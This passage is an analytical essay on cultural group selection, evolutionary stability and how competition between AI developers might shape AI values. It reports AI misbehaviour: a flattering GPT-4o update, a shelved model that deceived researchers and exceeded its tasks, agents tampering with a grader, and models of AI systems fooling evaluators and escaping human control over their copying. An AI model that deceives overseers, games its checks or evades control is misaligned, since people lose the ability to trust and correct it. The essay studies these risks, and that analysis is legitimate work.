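People also cooperate in armies and irrigation schemes, where thousands contribute and hardly anyone would notice if one person shirked. Charles Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* that a tribe whose members were always ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. But a coward in a brave tribe shares in the victory and is more likely to survive the battle, so cowards become more common within every tribe. People also marry and move between tribes, which usually keeps the tribes too genetically similar for battles between them to offset the spread of cowards.

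Groups can stay different in their customs more easily than in their genes. Newcomers can't change their genes, but they can adopt local customs, and they have good reason to if the locals punish people who don't. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson helped develop the theory of *cultural group selection*, in which norms spread because the groups that hold them do better than others. A successful group's norms can spread because the group grows or conquers its neighbours, because other groups copy it, or because outsiders move in and adopt its norms.

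### Why groups have to differ

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. Everyone has 10 offspring, plus 10 times the fraction of their group that cooperates, but cooperators have 2 fewer because helping others takes effort. Offspring behave like their parents.

| | Cooperators now | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Cooperators in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 of 100 | 16 | 18 | 1,280 of 1,640 (78%) |
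| Second group | 20 of 100 | 10 | 12 | 200 of 1,160 (17%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | | | 1,480 of 2,800 (53%) |

The share of cooperators falls within each group, but their share of the whole population rises from 50 to about 53 per cent because the group with more cooperators grows faster. If both groups start with 50 cooperators, the groups grow equally fast, and the overall share of cooperators falls to about 46 per cent.

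Let *p* be the overall fraction of cooperators and *V* the variance of the fractions in the two groups. With groups of equal size, cooperators gain overall when

*V* / [*p*(1 − *p*)] > 2/10,

where 2 is the cost of cooperating and 10 is the benefit of living in a fully cooperative group. In the first example *V* is 0.3², or 0.09, and the left side is 0.36. If the groups had 70 and 30 cooperators, it would be 0.16, and cooperation would decline. Moving people around has the same effect. If 15 randomly chosen members of each group changed places before anyone had offspring, the groups would have about 71 and 29 cooperators, and that is already too similar.

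Even if nobody moves between the groups, the gain is temporary. If both groups keep reproducing in this way, cooperators reach about 60 per cent of the population after five generations. By then most people belong to the first group, where the share of defectors is still rising, and after eleven generations cooperators make up less than half of the population.

Punishment can stop this decline. If the first group's members could reduce each defector's offspring by 3 without having fewer themselves, defectors there would have 15 offspring and cooperators 16. Cooperating would then be in everyone's own interest, and competition between groups would only have to spread the rule. Boyd has written that the theory, understood this way, predicts norms that benefit the group and persist through self-interest, not that people will be altruists.

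To explain sincere loyalty, Richerson and Boyd add that if groups punished rule-breakers for long enough, people who took readily to rules would have had more children, and genes for feelings such as sympathy and loyalty could have spread. Like Boehm's account of conscience, this explanation depends on punishment having affected how many children people had.

### Clans in New Guinea

Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson asked in 1995 whether groups die out often enough for this kind of selection to matter. They collected reports on warfare in New Guinea, which Turchin summarises in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of groups died out in each 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7 per cent. Typically, a clan lost a war and its members scattered to live with relatives in other clans, so the clan's customs could disappear even though most of its people survived.

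At the median rate, a useful custom would still spread slowly. If only groups without the custom die out, and the surviving groups split at random to replace them, the ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it grows by a fifth each generation. The custom would then take about 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from 10 per cent of groups to 90 per cent. Soltis and colleagues likewise concluded that it would take at least 500 years. That may be fast enough to explain how large societies developed over several millennia, but it is too slow to explain the many customs that change within a lifetime.

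Turchin doubts that these wars caused much selection. Among the Mae Enga, one of the peoples in the study, about 35 per cent of men died from causes related to war, but their clans mostly fought one another and shared a language and culture. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole peoples rarely replaced their neighbours. Even very harsh competition can therefore have little effect on culture if the competitors are nearly alike.

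### Companies and trust

Companies die out much more often than peoples do. The economist Patrick Francois argues in the press release *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* (2018) that employers who can't get their staff to cooperate are likely to lose out to those who can. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele tested whether people in more competitive industries are more trusting in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* (2018). They measured trust with a survey question about whether most people can be trusted, and competition by the share of an industry's sales that went to companies outside the largest fifty.

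Among 614 American workers, those in more competitive industries were more trusting. This could have many causes, so Francois and colleagues also looked at what happened when American states began to let in banks from other states. More credit became available, and people started more companies. Trust hardly changed for three years and then began to rise. ProSocial World (2021) gives the example of a state where half the people trusted others at the time of the reform, and at least 62 per cent did about a decade later.

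In Germany, Francois and colleagues followed the same workers over time. Workers' trust in others tended to rise when they moved to more competitive industries and fall when they moved to less competitive ones. Higher pay doesn't explain this, since those who moved to more competitive industries earned no more than before.

Francois and colleagues ran an experiment in Paris. In each of 19 rounds, players had ten euros and a new partner, and chose how much to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5 and split it equally between the two partners, so each euro returned only 75 cents to the person who gave it. The median contribution began at around two euros and fell below one. In a second version, a pair received its share only if its fund was at least as large as that of a rival pair. The median contribution stayed above six euros for most of that game. Afterwards,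 67 per cent of the players in the second version said that people can be trusted, compared with 51 per cent of the others.

The psychologist Oliver Curry objected that virtually every theory of cooperation predicts this result, since people cooperate more when cooperating pays more, according to Darwinian Business' *Cultural group selection in the workplace* (2018). The payoffs in the experiment support this objection. If everyone else puts in ten euros, a selfish player who does the same earns 15, while one who keeps everything earns ten. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* describes a similar experiment and explains that competition between groups aligns each person's interest with the group's. No pair in the Paris experiment died out or produced new pairs, so that experiment is better evidence about how people respond to incentives than about how norms spread by selection.

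The experiment does provide some evidence about attitudes, however. A generous contribution by a rival pair raised a player's trust as much as one by a partner, even though it made the player less likely to be paid. Players seem to have treated generosity from either side as evidence about people in general. But they changed partners and rivals in every round, so they had no lasting group to be loyal to, unlike members of a tribe or a company.

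Another criticism is that groups often improve their rules without any selection between groups. For example, fishermen at Alanya in Turkey were overfishing in the 1970s. After about ten years of trial and error, they agreed on a system for sharing the fishing grounds that made cheating easy to detect.

Field studies of the theory also disagree. Arizona State University's *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020) reports that Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew tested predictions of the theory and confirmed them. But *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca* (2016) found no support for two central predictions, that the cultural group is what evolves and that selection makes cultures more uniform. Some societies have clearly displaced others because of how they were organised, but researchers still dispute how much of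 human cooperation this explains.

### Copies, distillation and imitation

Like tribes, AI developers compete, have their own methods, and can fail. The findings about companies and trust concern employees, but if competition between developers is to shape the values of AI systems, the relevant group members are the copies of each developer's models.

Exact copying removes the problem that undermined cooperation inside the two groups. Suppose that one group consists of 100 copies of a cooperative model and the other of 100 copies of a model that always defects. No defector can arise among the cooperators through a copying error. By the same formula, each cooperator has 18 successors and each defector has 10, so cooperators go from 50 to 64 per cent of the total in a single generation, and their share of their own group never falls. Customers who give copies different instructions or train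 them further would bring back some variation.

This example assumes that a model spreads because its copies help one another, which is plausible when a company runs many copies as a team. A team whose members share what they find and admit their mistakes should finish a software project sooner, so customers would buy more of its time. Selection would then favour models that cooperate well with their teammates, but it would not favour cooperation with a stranger the team was negotiating with.

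Differences between AI developers are harder to preserve than differences between human groups. Human groups stay distinct partly because outsiders find their complicated institutions hard to copy. AI developers have trade secrets, but their engineers change jobs, they publish some of their methods, and they train on much of the same human writing. Developers can also copy each other through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Boudry and Friederich expect copying to be especially common where companies publish their models.

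Distillation passes on a model's dispositions less completely than copying its weights does. A copy has all the original's dispositions, including those nobody has tested, while a distilled model learns from whichever of the original's answers its developer collected. If these were mostly answers to programming questions, the new model might learn to program like the original without learning to treat people as it does. If the original flattered users in those answers, the new model could learn to do the same.

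Imitation between developers can spread a good trait quickly. If one company's honest model won customers, others could train theirs to be honest, and honesty would spread without any company going out of business. But once the models were equally honest, competition could no longer favour honesty, because customers couldn't choose a more honest model over a less honest one. If every developer had copied flattery instead, customers who disliked it would have no other kind of model to switch to. Competition between developers might then select for very little, even if it was fierce, as with fighting between the clans of the Mae Enga.

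The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence about how alike the models are. Models from three companies behaved very differently in Vallinder and Hughes's donation game, but nearly all the recent models in *CoopEval* defected in single games. In both experiments, the models were told to do as well as possible for themselves, so the results don't show how similar they would be without that instruction.

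### What customers reward

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, expects AI systems that serve us slightly better to multiply until they take over. But customers choose AI systems, and they may not be the people those systems affect.

Customers have good reason to reward helpfulness and reliability, since they notice when an agent fails to finish a job and soon learn if it deletes their files. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* reviews experiments in which competition made sellers more trustworthy when buyers had even minimal information about sellers' past behavior. It also describes the opposite concern, that markets weaken moral restraint by encouraging people to think only of gain. Which effect is stronger depends on the institutions around the market. Boudry and Friederich likewise note that companies can beat their rivals by satisfying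 customers better or by manipulating them into buying.

An AI's fairness to outsiders is harder to sell to customers. Suppose an honest purchasing agent saves its owner 40 euros on a typical deal, while another saves 50 by lying about having a competing offer. Owners who compare savings will choose the second, and the sellers it deceives have no say because they aren't the developer's customers.

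Sellers could refuse to deal with agents they know to be dishonest. If a fraction *r* of them refused, the dishonest agent would save an average of 50(1 − *r*), which is less than 40 when more than a fifth of sellers refuse. Exact copying helps, because a seller who catches one copy lying learns something about all the others. But this works only if sellers can tell which model they are dealing with and have enough alternatives to turn business away. It also doesn't protect people the agent harms without making a deal with them, such as neighbours or members of the public, because they have no deal to refuse.

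Even when honesty does sell, the market rewards honest behaviour whatever the motive behind it, as reciprocity and reputation do.

### Two models that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The new version praised users' bad ideas and agreed with almost anything they said, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Users in a trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

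Customers thus selected for flattery and then against it. A user who gives a pleasant reply a thumbs-up is judging only that reply, and would have to see many replies, or other people's examples, to notice that the model praises everything. The public reaction corrected a mistake that training and the trial had both encouraged. It may have worked only because the flattery was so crude. A model that flattered users slightly more skilfully might have kept its good ratings without causing an outcry. Some customers also wanted the warmth. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, many users complained, and the company soon offered GPT-4o again to paying customers.

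In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was due to launch in October and was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, but in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

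OpenAI's decision to shelve the agent is good evidence against the idea that a developer under competitive pressure will release whatever is most capable, but weaker evidence that developers select for cooperative values. An agent that ignores instructions and uses programs without permission is a bad product, so OpenAI's commercial interest and its concern for safety may both have favoured shelving it. A harder test would be whether a developer would shelve a model that obeyed its owner perfectly but cheated everyone else. The decision also depended on the testers noticing the deception.

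### Races between developers

Shelving a model gives rivals a chance to get ahead. People who fear a *race to the bottom* argue that developers will therefore keep cutting back on safety, even if they would all prefer to be careful. Suppose two developers each choose whether to test for several more months, with the usual payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where testing counts as cooperating and releasing early as defecting. Both release early and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had tested.

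Boudry and Friederich reply that other dangerous technologies became safer under competition, and Hendrycks accepts that this can happen. Airlines compete partly on safety and investigate every accident thoroughly, because passengers avoid an airline they think is dangerous. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to expensive legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear energy predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety, but nuclear energy became one of the safest energy sources per unit of electricity.

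These examples show that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. Aviation is a favourable case, however, because passengers who choose a careless airline risk their own lives, whereas the owner of a dishonest purchasing agent puts other people at risk. Nuclear energy is a closer comparison. A reactor accident harms people who live nearby, whether or not they buy its electricity, and customers can't tell from the electricity they receive how safely a power station is run. Regulation therefore had to provide much of the pressure for safety that passengers' choices put on airlines. Some analysts think it went too far and held back a technology that could have reduced air pollution and climate change.

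Boudry and Friederich discuss two reasons why regulation might work less well for AI than for nuclear reactors or aircraft. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, and can design tests for each, while a general AI system could cause harm in a huge number of ways. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than neural networks. Boudry and Friederich grant that both differences make AI harder to control, but deny that either would favour selfish systems. They argue that because AI has so many uses, it will face many kinds of tests and rules, all set by people with some foresight. Breeders also succeeded for thousands of years without knowing about genes, though they sometimes had nasty surprises, such as poisonous potato varieties.

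The reply about opacity is reasonable if the surprises are small enough to learn from. Farmers could discard a poisonous potato after a few people fell ill, and airlines learned from crashes that nobody could overlook. But an AI system's unfair treatment of strangers might be spread over millions of small deals and never produce a recognisable accident.

In the example of the two developers, regulation works by changing the payoffs. If a regulator fines any developer 2.5 for skipping the extra tests, a developer that releases early earns 2.5 when its rival tests, compared with 3 from testing. When its rival doesn't test, it earns −1.5, compared with 0 from testing. Both developers therefore test. If the regulator catches only half of those who skip the tests, the fine has to be more than 4 to have the same effect.

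The fine also has to apply to both developers. If one is in a country that doesn't impose it, that developer still does best by releasing early. The regulated developer then tests and gets 0, while its rival gets 5. Customers might move to the less careful company, and the rule would have changed which developer led the market without making that developer's models any safer. Hendrycks's argument that a few careful developers are not enough is strongest here. A regulator could limit the damage by requiring the same tests of any model sold in its country, so that foreign developers would have to comply to sell there.

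Such tests could also cover behavior that customers have little reason to check, such as whether an agent lies to the other side in a negotiation. Developers would then have a commercial reason to train agents to treat outsiders fairly, at least in the situations the regulator tests.

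## Evolutionary stability when change is fast

When biologists say that selection favours a trait, they usually mean that the trait would win if conditions stayed the same for long enough. People foraged for hundreds of thousands of years, so this is often a fair way to think about human dispositions. But AI developers release new models every few months, and the market, the rules and the models can change before selection has finished.

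### When a strategy is stable

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of an *evolutionarily stable strategy* in 1972. It is a strategy that a rare alternative can't displace once nearly everyone uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out the two conditions that define it. Let *E*(*A*, *B*) be what a player using strategy *A* earns against a player using *B*. A strategy *S* is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative *M*:

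1. *E*(*S*, *S*) is at least as large as *E*(*M*, *S*).
2. If those two are equal, *E*(*S*, *M*) is larger than *E*(*M*, *M*).

A rare newcomer nearly always meets players who use the common strategy, so its success depends mostly on how well it does against them. If it does as well against them as they do against each other, its few meetings with other newcomers decide whether it spreads. With the usual payoffs, defection is evolutionarily stable in a single Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperation isn't.

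Biologists who use these conditions to predict what a population will do also assume that:

- the population is so large that luck averages out
- newcomers are rare and try one new strategy at a time
- the payoffs and the available strategies stay the same
- selection has time to remove one kind of newcomer before the next arrives.

Even when all of this holds, a game may have no stable strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, always playing rock isn't stable because it loses to paper. Choosing among the three at random isn't stable either. A newcomer who always plays rock does as well against random players as they do against one another, and they do no better against the newcomer than another rock player would.

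### Repeated play and the starting point

The copiers described earlier, who cooperate first and then repeat their partner's last move, use a strategy called *tit-for-tat*. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability *w*, so that a game lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − *w*) in total. A constant defector who meets one earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. Tit-for-tat does at least as well when

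3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*),

which is true when *w* is at least one half. At exactly one half both earn 6, so the second condition applies. Two defectors then earn 2 from each other, while a tit-for-tat player earns only 1 from a defector, so defectors can still spread. The chance of another round has to be slightly higher than one half. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, puts the general result as a requirement that "the shadow of the future is long enough".

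Deterring a subtler cheat requires a higher *w*. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worse than steady cooperation only if *w* is above two thirds. The players also must not know which round is the last. In a game of exactly ten rounds, a player who plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 against a tit-for-tat player, whereas two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each.

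In the earlier ten-round example, copiers died out if they were too rare. The share that tit-for-tat needs depends on the chance of another round. If pairs form at random, it does better than constant defection only when its share of the population is above

(1 − *w*)/(3*w* − 1).

| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Share tit-for-tat needs in order to spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 50% |
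| 0.75 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |

At 0.9, if points are numbers of offspring, tit-for-tat players grow from 10 per cent of a population to more than half after 13 generations, but they die out if they start at 5 per cent. When these are the only two strategies, both are evolutionarily stable, so whether a population will cooperate depends on its starting mix as well as the payoffs. A few tit-for-tat players can still spread if they meet one another more often than chance. At 0.9, they need only one in 21 of their games to be with each other.

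A cooperative population can also become vulnerable to defectors without anyone noticing. Among tit-for-tat players, someone who always cooperates earns exactly what they do. The two strategies tie on both conditions for evolutionary stability, so selection doesn't keep unconditional cooperators out, and their numbers can rise by chance. Over an average of ten rounds, a defector earns 50 from an unconditional cooperator and 14 from a tit-for-tat player, while players using either cooperative strategy earn 30 from each other. Defectors can therefore invade once unconditional cooperators make up more than four ninths of the population. They do most harm to the unconditional cooperators, so tit-for-tat may recover, but only if enough players still use it.

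### How long selection takes

Suppose a variant leaves 1 per cent more copies than its rivals in each generation. The ratio of the variant to its rivals then grows by a factor of 1.01 per generation. For the variant to rise from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, this ratio has to go from 1/99 to 99, a 9,801-fold increase. That takes about 920 generations, or some 23,000 years at 25 years per generation, and people have existed long enough for many such changes.

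In a short series of model releases, selection can spread only dispositions with large advantages. The table shows how large the advantage must be to produce the same change in fewer steps.

| Releases available | Advantage needed per release |
|---|---|
| 10 | 151% |
| 20 | 58% |
| 40 | 26% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 920 | 1% |

At four releases a year, 40 releases would take ten years. An advantage of 26 per cent is large but not absurd for a commercial product. If two kinds of model started with equal market shares, the one with this advantage would have 56 per cent after the next release. Customers might well switch that fast for a lower price or a more capable model, but they are much less likely to do so for a model that is slightly fairer to strangers.

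The advantage also has to last. With a 26 per cent advantage, a variant that starts at 1 per cent reaches half the market after 20 releases. If buyers' tastes then reversed, it would fall back to 1 per cent after 20 more releases.

Developers can change the dispositions of every copy of a model with one round of training, without waiting for selection to spread the change. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, for example, made the model flatter people. Over the next few dozen releases, selection for small advantages is therefore likely to matter much less than what developers choose to reward, or reward by mistake.

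### Why AI competition may never settle

Competition between AI systems breaks each of the assumptions behind evolutionary stability.

Only a few companies make the leading models, so a new strategy isn't rare even if only one of them adopts it. For example, five developers might have models that all defect when they play one another in games averaging ten rounds. If one developer switches to tit-for-tat, its model averages 9 points per partner and the others average 11, so the switch fails. If two developers switch together, their models average 14.25 and the remaining defectors average 12. Two matching mutants would hardly ever meet in a population of millions, but two companies can easily adopt the same strategy by reading the same research paper or copying each other.

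AI developers can also introduce new strategies deliberately and in many copies at once. A developer whose model handles 8 per cent of all dealings could retrain it from constant defection to tit-for-tat, and the population would immediately cross the 6 per cent threshold. Where the threshold is 50 per cent, a developer with most of the market could end cooperation just as abruptly with a single update. Copies of one model change and fail together, so having millions of them doesn't average out chance events as having millions of animals does.

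Finally, the rules change during play. Suppose that tit-for-tat players have reached 30 per cent of the population and are spreading in games that continue after each round with probability 0.9. A new marketplace then makes it easy to switch partners, which lowers the probability to 0.6. Tit-for-tat now needs half the population to spread, so it starts to decline, although nobody has become less willing to cooperate. Companies, regulators and customers can make changes like this, and so can AI systems if they negotiate the terms on which they meet.

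None of this favours selfishness in particular. A repeatedly disturbed population might spend long periods cooperating or long periods in conflict, and knowing which strategies are stable would not help us much in predicting which outcome to expect.

### Whether fast learners settle quickly

Change that looks fast to people might be slow for AI agents. A population reaches a stable outcome after its members have made enough adjustments, however many years those take. Agents that adjust thousands of times between model releases could therefore reach one long before their developers change anything.

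Simulations by McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, support this reply but also show that settling quickly can be bad for everyone. Pairs of simple learners played a long repeated game in which cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 2. Each learner started with a random strategy, tried small changes, and kept those that raised its own payoff. McAvoy and colleagues ran each of 100,000 pairs until neither learner had accepted a change in 10,000 attempts. The learners settled, but only about 6 per cent of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and the overwhelming majority ended in mutual defection.

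Most pairs ended up cooperating when only one of the two learners was selfish. The other tried to raise the pair's total payoff when their payoffs were about equal, and to reduce the gap when they weren't. It began to cooperate in ways that depended on what its selfish partner did, until cooperating became the partner's best reply. It needed both aims, because a learner that pursued only the total let its partner exploit it, and one that pursued only equality often left both with equal but low payoffs.

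McAvoy and colleagues then let the two kinds of learner compete, with the more successful kind becoming more common. Selfish learners won when payoffs were compared after fewer than about 20 learning steps, but after about 60 steps fair-minded learners won, and even a small number of them could take over a selfish population. Selection for individual success therefore favoured learners that did not aim at it, as long as they had enough time to learn before their payoffs were compared. In some other games, where selfish learners already did well together, fair-minded ones had no such advantage.

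This result bears more directly on intrinsic values than tit-for-tat does, because selection acts on what the learners are trying to achieve. It also suggests that the relative speed of two processes matters more than the absolute speed of either. A company that tried several training objectives and kept whichever produced the best bargainer after a week might choose a selfish one. If it judged the agents after a year with the same partners, it might choose a fair-minded one. However, McAvoy and colleagues compared only two main ways of learning, and the fair-minded learner had to know its partner's payoffs, which agents working for rival companies would often keep secret.

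People seem to learn somewhat like the fair-minded learners. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against computer programs. A person earned the most money against either program by cooperating in every round, but one program was generous and the other took most of the gains. People cooperated about 31 per cent of the time at first, but by the end they cooperated 85 per cent of the time with the generous program and only 33 per cent with the other. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing against a computer, so they may not extend the same sense of fairness to AI agents.

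### When AI systems design their successors

Standard evolutionary models also assume that offspring resemble their parents. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris dropped this assumption in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (April 2026). In his model, AI programs design their own successors, which may have little in common with the programs that designed them. People decide how much computing power each program's successors get, and this amount is the program's *fitness*. Random mutations can reverse one another, but Harris treats design as movement along the branches of an infinite tree, with no way back to an earlier design.

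In this model, a program's own fitness matters less than the fitness of the line it starts. Suppose one program triples its numbers but designs successors that only replace themselves, while another doubles its numbers and designs successors that also double theirs. The second line is ahead after two generations and has more than 300 times as many members after ten. Harris proves that fitness need not rise over time. If each program designs a single successor, there are no variants to select among, and every program could be less fit than the one before.

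Fitness rises to the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a *locked* copy, which only produces exact copies of itself. Locked copies preserve a successful program until a fitter one appears. Suppose a program doubles its numbers each generation, and a tenth of its successors are locked copies while the rest are duds that only replace themselves. Ten generations later, the locked copies make up 99 per cent of the population.

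Developers who store a model's weights and can run them again have something like a locked copy. But Harris also assumes that each program's fitness is fixed, whereas a stored model would soon lose its customers if its rivals improved. Fixed fitness also rules out games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a tit-for-tat player can earn 30 or 9 depending on its partner. Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out interaction between lineages, coalitions, and responses to what people do. We therefore can't use Harris's model to determine whether self-designing AI systems would cooperate with one another.

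In the model, Harris supposes that a program gains computing power partly by being useful and partly by fooling the people who evaluate it. If usefulness contributes at most 10 to fitness, deception contributes at most 3, and the two are added together, the highest possible fitness is 13. A population that converges on this maximum has to be as deceptive as possible, as well as being as useful as possible.

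This conclusion also assumes that a program can become more deceptive without becoming less useful, and that deceptiveness and usefulness evolve independently. If evaluators took more computing power from the deceivers they caught than undetected ones gained, selection would work against deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people, but programs could still cheat the tests, as the OpenAI agents that tampered with their grader did. It is also hard to write an objective test for whether a negotiator treated a stranger fairly.

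### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao's model of penalties and evasion shows how AI systems might get around human control. They also ask when selection would favour helping people even if there were no penalties. In their model, people and AI systems affect each other's population sizes. They reported in November 2026 that helping can work as insurance.

Copies of one model share weights, data centres and suppliers, so one failure can hit them all at once. OpenAI, for example, reported running about 10,000 agents at the same time on one mathematical problem. If people repair the systems that have helped them and leave the others broken, a lineage that helps people is more likely to survive such a failure.

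In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, each copy leaves two successors in an ordinary generation if it uses all its resources to copy itself, and 1.8 if it uses a tenth of them to help people. A shared failure occurs in one generation out of twenty, after which people restore every copy that helped and no others. The table shows how lineages with different shares of helpful copies would grow.

| Copies that help people | Growth in an ordinary generation | Growth in a failure | Long-run growth per generation |
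|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2.00 | × 0 | dies out at the first failure |
| 10% | × 1.98 | × 0.10 | × 1.71 |
| 50% | × 1.90 | × 0.50 | × 1.78 |
| All | × 1.80 | × 1.00 | × 1.75 |

Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so one very bad generation can undo many good ones. The lineage in which half the copies help grows fastest in the long run. Lo and Zhao show that when people restore only helpful copies, and AI systems can't restore themselves, the best share of helpful copies is the probability of a failure divided by the fraction by which helping reduces growth, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. Here that is 0.05/0.1, or one half. If failures happened only once in a hundred generations, it would be a tenth.

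In this model, selection favours a lineage in which each copy helps people about half the time, because that rate gives the lineage the best level of insurance. An agent that cared about people would presumably help them whenever it could.

People also have to recognise which systems helped them. If they restored helpful copies 80 per cent of the time and unhelpful ones 20 per cent of the time, the best share would fall from 50 to 18 per cent. Below an accuracy of about 74 per cent, selection would favour no help. Checking takes effort, and people who don't check also benefit from helpful AI systems, so Lo and Zhao expect that people might stop checking.

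AI systems must also keep needing people. With perfect recognition, selection stops favouring help once the systems can restore themselves about half as well as people can restore them. They might reach this point by investing in their own repairs. The same would happen if they became so numerous that people could repair only a small fraction of them.

The insurance works as described only if copies act independently, so that some are helping whenever a failure occurs. If all the copies do the same thing in each generation, a lineage can't insure itself by having only some of them help, and selection favours either always helping or never helping. In the example, it would favour never helping once the systems could restore themselves as little as 16 per cent as well as people can. Independence is one of the more doubtful assumptions, because identical copies with similar instructions may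 well behave alike.

People could avoid depending on rare disasters by rewarding helpful systems in ordinary times as well. If people could always tell which systems were helpful, and the reward made up for what those systems lost by helping, selection would favour helping all the time. Customers do something similar when they pay for good service, though they reward help to themselves more readily than help to everyone.

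Selection might favour some help from AI systems, but not enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity makes the human population grow and self-serving activity makes it shrink, with larger effects as AI systems become more numerous. They drew 400,000 combinations of values for the unknown quantities, without ordinary rewards and with AI systems unable to restore themselves. There was enough help for people to survive in 2.4 per cent of the draws. With a reward worth a fifth of a system's normal output, this figure rose to 36.4 per cent. The results show how much the outcome depends on rewards, but they are not probabilities of survival, because the ranges were only illustrative.

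Luck can also decide the outcome. In one set of simulations, people's ability to repair AI systems grew with the human population. All 1,000 runs began in the same state and differed only in when failures occurred. In 52 per cent of the runs, the share of help passed the level people needed within ten human generations. Early failures made this more likely because they slowed the growth of the AI population while the human population was still growing.

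Most of these results assume that AI systems adopt the best share of help at once. Lo and Zhao also simulated how long selection would take after people stopped controlling which systems could copy themselves, with 50 AI generations for each human one. The typical time to get close to the best share was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years. During the first human generation, the average share of help stayed at 87 per cent or more in all three cases. In one case, it was falling towards 20 per cent, below the 33 per cent people needed to survive.
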